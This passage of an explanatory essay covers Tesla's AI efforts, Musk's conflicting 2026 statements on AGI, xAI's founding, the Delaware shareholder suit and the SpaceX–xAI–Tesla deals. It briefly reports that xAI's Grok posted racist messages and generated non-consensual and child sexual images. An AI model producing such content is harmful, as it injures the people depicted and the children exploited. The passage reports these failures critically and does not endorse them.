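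Tesla meanwhile did most of its training on Nvidia hardware, including a cluster of about 50,000 chips that it completed at its Texas factory in late 2024. Anyone with enough money could have bought the same hardware, so Dojo gave Tesla no lasting advantage over Google, which had been designing its own training chips since before Musk left OpenAI.

Karpathy's plan did not include Optimus, a humanoid robot. Musk announced it in August 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume, and a prototype walked on stage a year later. He hoped to build about 5,000 in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. At the same time, he announced that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X and use the space to build robots.

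Tesla's spending grew along with these ambitions. In January 2025 it said its capital spending on AI had totaled about $5 billion, half of what Sutskever had thought in 2017 might buy all the hardware needed for AGI. The cost of competing had risen much faster. In 2024 alone, Alphabet's capital spending was about $52 billion, while Tesla's was about $11 billion, including its car factories. For 2026, Tesla planned to spend more than $20 billion on factories, robots and compute.

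### Is a driving system a step towards AGI?

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which defined AGI by the ability to outperform people at most valuable work, much as OpenAI later did in its counterclaims. Musk replied, "Sounds fine." He therefore accepted, or at least did not dispute, a definition that covers far more than a car needs to do.

Tesla's driving software turns images from the car's cameras into steering, braking and acceleration. It learns mainly from recordings of human drivers. It has to react within a fraction of a second on a computer that fits in the car, which limits how large the network can be. The systems that most people now associate with progress towards AGI run in data centres and learn from enormous collections of text, computer code and images. They can draft a contract or write a program. A driving network has neither the training nor the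 outputs for those tasks, and improving its driving does not by itself give it these abilities.

Musk links Tesla to AGI through its AI's training on the physical world. In November 2015 he offered OpenAI "insane amounts of real world sensor data" from Tesla, which he said was several orders of magnitude more than any other company had. At the 2021 event where he announced Optimus, he described Tesla's cars as robots on wheels and argued that the same cameras, chips and neural networks could run a humanoid. In 2022 he suggested that Tesla might play a role in AGI because its AI trains against the outside world. On this view, an AI trained only on text misses much of what people know about objects, movement, and cause and effect.

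This argument has some merit, because a great deal of valuable work is physical, and a robot that could do most of it in unfamiliar places, following spoken instructions, would be a strong candidate for AGI under almost any definition. But the hard part is making a robot that general. Tesla took more than a decade to get from its first driver-assistance system to a few driverless taxis, and driving is a single task with fixed controls and written rules. A household or factory robot would have to handle thousands of tasks and would need the language and reasoning that driving software lacks. Tesla has cameras, chips and data that would help, but in January 2026 its robot was still doing little useful work, even in Tesla's own buildings.

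### What Musk said in 2026

On 4 March 2026 Musk wrote on X that "Tesla will be one of the companies to make AGI". He added that it would probably be the first to make it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", apparently meaning a machine that can handle physical objects. The post became Exhibit 1444.

But less than eight weeks later, Musk said under oath in Oakland that "Tesla is not pursuing AGI." Its AI was for driving, "literally just trying to make the car drive from A to B safely", according to *Tesla is not pursuing AGI* (2026). Asked whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI, he answered "No". Electrek's *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* (2026) treats his two statements as a plain contradiction.

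The post and the testimony can just about be reconciled, because the post is a prediction and the testimony describes the present. Lopatto and Field reported that when the subject came up again, Musk said Tesla was not *currently* working on AGI.

But this defence makes the post look rather empty. If Tesla had no concrete plans for AGI in April, Musk had little basis in March for telling its investors and customers that it would be among the first to build AGI. The post also implies that a capable enough humanoid would count as AGI, in which case Tesla was working towards AGI by building Optimus. The description of Tesla's AI as getting a car from A to B leaves out the robot, three months after Musk had given up two car models to make room for it.

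Each statement also suited its audience. Tesla's share price depends heavily on what investors expect from its AI, so Musk had reason to promise AGI on X. In court, he had reason to tell the jury that Tesla was "not directly competitive with OpenAI", because the more his companies competed with OpenAI, the more his lawsuit looked like an attack on a rival.

Musk's 2018 emails, including the one to Gabe Newell, suggest that he did mean Tesla to pursue AGI, and his testimony about 2026 is not evidence against this. By the time of the trial, he had another company for that purpose. In the same testimony, he said that xAI was pursuing AGI and was "technically competitive" with OpenAI, though much smaller.

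## Why did Musk found xAI instead of building AGI at Tesla?

OpenAI found investors soon after Musk dismissed its chances. In March 2019 its leaders created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Musk, who had failed to agree with the other founders on a for-profit company in 2017, held no shares in this one.

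Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put in $1 billion that July and another $2 billion in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Microsoft then committed a reported $10 billion more. Its first $3 billion averaged about $750 million a year over the four years between Musk's 0% email and ChatGPT. That was less than the billions a year Musk had called for, but it was enough to produce ChatGPT. OpenAI has needed far more since.

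OpenAI dropped its profit cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares. In January 2026 its finance chief put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion. By May OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

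### A third option

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The public did not learn of xAI until April.

Signing the letter was not quite hypocritical, since xAI had no model near GPT-4's level and Musk could have observed the pause. But he would have given up nothing by observing it, because he could have kept hiring researchers and buying chips while OpenAI paused.

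In a television interview that April, Musk said he wanted a "third option" besides Google and OpenAI, which he thought Microsoft now controlled, and admitted that he was starting late. He had made the same argument for founding OpenAI in 2015, but now he counted OpenAI among the dangers. He launched xAI publicly on 12 July with 11 colleagues, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, and said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe.

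This purpose was also Musk's plan for making AI safe. He said xAI would build a "maximally curious" AI that cared about finding the truth. He argued that such an AI would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He thought this was safer than programming an AI with a fixed morality, which might be wrong or might turn into its opposite.

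The argument has a large gap, because an AI could find people interesting without caring about their welfare. Biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. A curious AI might also find something more interesting to do with the Earth than leave people on it. Even if curiosity made an AI safe, Musk had not explained how to train a system to be curious or how to check that the training had worked.

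xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. Axios noted during the trial that Grok had a tendency to post racist messages, produce images of adults without their consent and generate explicit images of children. These failures say little about a future AGI, but they do show that xAI had trouble controlling the system it already had.

### Why not inside Tesla?

On a call with Tesla's investors in July 2023, Musk said he founded xAI because some of the world's best AI researchers were willing to join a startup but not a large, established company like Tesla. He argued that it was better for them to work at a startup he ran than to go somewhere else.

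Recruitment is a plausible reason. A founding researcher at xAI could receive a stake in a new company that might grow a hundredfold, while Tesla was already worth more than $800 billion. Tesla's failure to attract OpenAI's researchers in 2018 also supports Musk's explanation. But recruitment does not explain why he also hired people for xAI who already worked at Tesla. In April 2024 Ethan Knight became the fourth Tesla engineer to join xAI, Hetzner reported. Musk replied that Knight had been about to leave for OpenAI: "It was either xAI or them." He added that Tesla still had more than 200 excellent engineers working on AI and self-driving.

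Musk gave a second explanation in January 2024, when he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. That would give him influence but still let other shareholders overrule him. Without that share, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He held about 13% at the time because he had sold billions of dollars' worth of Tesla shares to buy X, then called Twitter.

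By then xAI was ten months old, so the post can't prove why he founded it. But it fits his earlier behaviour, since he had also set a quarter as his minimum share of OpenAI's board. At xAI he had control from the start, without having to ask public shareholders for it. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that could raise his stake to about 25% if he met its targets, but by then xAI had been running for more than two years.

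Money may also have mattered, though Musk did not give it as a reason. Tesla ended 2023 with about $29 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid to start an AGI laboratory, but the laboratory would soon have consumed Tesla's profits. SpaceX, whose accounts now include xAI, had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Tesla's shareholders might not have accepted such losses.

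Recruitment is the reason Musk gave closest to the event, while control fits his conduct over the longest period. Both probably counted.

xAI competed with Tesla for chips as well as people. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails from December 2023, that Musk had redirected 12,000 AI chips meant for Tesla to X, which shared computing power with xAI. In exchange, Tesla would get chips that X had ordered for later. Musk answered that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, so they would have sat in a warehouse. His answer is believable, because Tesla did not finish its large Texas cluster until late 2024. But he was making the decision for both Tesla and X.

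### The shareholders' lawsuit

Tesla shareholders sued Musk in June 2024 on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Tesla. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes their claims. Rhode Island's public pension fund claimed that Musk took a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla when he founded xAI. A second group, led by a Cleveland pension fund, accused him of hiring away Tesla's staff, diverting its chips and using its data to develop xAI's products. Both also accused Tesla's directors of failing to supervise him.

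Delaware law forbids a company's officers from taking an opportunity for themselves if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, and taking it would set their interests against the company's. Tesla had the money to start a laboratory in 2023, but it is less clear whether a chatbot company was in its line of business. The shareholders' case is helped by Musk's 2018 emails, in which he wrote that Tesla should take on Google in AI, while his defence can point to his testimony that Tesla is not pursuing AGI.

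The defendants had not yet had to answer that question in detail. They said the claims "nitpick" Musk's behaviour when investors should be grateful for their returns, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction* (2025). A lawyer for the other directors warned that the court could become "a corporate nanny". The investors' lawyer replied that Tesla had lost billions of dollars' worth of Musk's time to X and xAI.

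On 13 April 2026 the court dismissed the lawsuits, enforcing a Tesla rule that sends such cases to Texas, where the company had moved its legal home in June 2024. Shareholders had approved the rule hours after the Cleveland group sued. The court did not decide whether the accusations were true.

The move could end the case. Texas lets companies reserve these lawsuits for shareholders who own at least 3% of the shares, and only Musk owns that much of Tesla, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Tesla adopted the threshold after the shareholders in this case had sued, and legal scholars disagree or are unsure whether it would apply to them. The shareholders appealed to Delaware's highest court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The court does not appear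 to have ruled.

### How the companies came together

While the lawsuits were pending, Musk tied his companies more closely together. In March 2025 xAI merged with X in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In July Tesla began putting Grok in its cars, where it could talk to the driver but not control the car. Electrek (2026) reported that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly batteries for its data centres.

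In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916.3 million against, according to *Tesla invested $2B in Elon Musk’s xAI*, but the proposal failed because Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against. Tesla still agreed on 16 January 2026 to buy about $2 billion of xAI's shares, on what it called the same market terms as other investors.

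Tesla told shareholders that it was bringing AI into the physical world while xAI developed digital products such as Grok. According to Capacity, Musk argued that Tesla should invest if xAI could speed up its progress. This division of labour was far from his 2018 plan, in which Tesla would have owned the laboratory. The funding round valued xAI at an estimated $230 billion, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Invests $2 Billion in Musk’s xAI* (2026), so Tesla's $2 billion bought less than 1% of the company.

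SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, valuing it at $250 billion. Musk justified the merger by arguing that AI would need more electricity than was available on Earth and that SpaceX could put data centres in orbit. SpaceX said in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing that June, that it expected to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028. Tesla's stake in xAI became SpaceX shares.

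Tesla may now join them. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the two companies' boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they could agree on an all-share deal by the end of the year (Pritchard, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*). Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said at its annual meeting on 3 December that the companies had not reached an agreement and might not (Tiarsmith, 2026, *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"*).

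A merger would need votes in favor from more than half of all Tesla shares, so unvoted shares would in effect count against it. Tesla has well over three billion shares, so the merger would need at least 50% more votes than the xAI investment received.

Merging SpaceX and Tesla would also settle the question of control. Musk has about 84% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla, and could have about 74% at the combined company if his special voting shares carry over, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). A 74% share would be nearly three times what he asked for in January 2024, and well above the level at which other shareholders could overrule him.

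### Billions a year, but not from cars

xAI follows much of Musk's 2018 reasoning. He still wanted a counterweight to the leading laboratory, and he still thought that compute would decide the race. By September 2024 xAI had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis, as many as Sutskever had guessed Google Brain had in 2017.

xAI also raised money on the scale Musk had said was necessary. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it borrowed, and $20 billion in January 2026. That makes $42 billion in 20 months.

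Almost none of the money xAI raised came from selling cars. Apart from Tesla's $2 billion, it came from SpaceX, lenders and outside investors, including investment funds, Gulf states and Nvidia. Tesla could not have matched that funding for long. Its profits from 2020 through 2025 total about $45 billion, only slightly more than xAI raised in those 20 months. To provide as much, Tesla, the "cash cow" in Karpathy's plan, would have had to give up nearly all of those six years' profits.

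Musk may have been right in 2018 that investors would not yet fund AGI development. They changed their minds because ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI, attracted paying customers before anyone had built AGI. Tesla helped xAI indirectly, because its rise had led investors to trust Musk with billions of dollars.

Those investors expect a return, which made xAI awkward for Musk in court. He testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios, and later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether being for-profit made an AI company less safe. Musk said it "creates some safety risk", Bloomberg reported, and agreed that xAI had that risk too.

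Musk said he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". The distinction makes sense as a complaint about money, because donors expect a charity to keep its purpose, while xAI's investors knew they were buying shares in a business. But starting as a for-profit does not make xAI any safer, because a company faces the same pressure to earn a return however it began.

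xAI did start with a formal commitment to more than profit, as a public benefit corporation, the same legal form Musk had registered for OpenAI in 2017. It had given up that status by May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported on the following year. Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission less than three months earlier.
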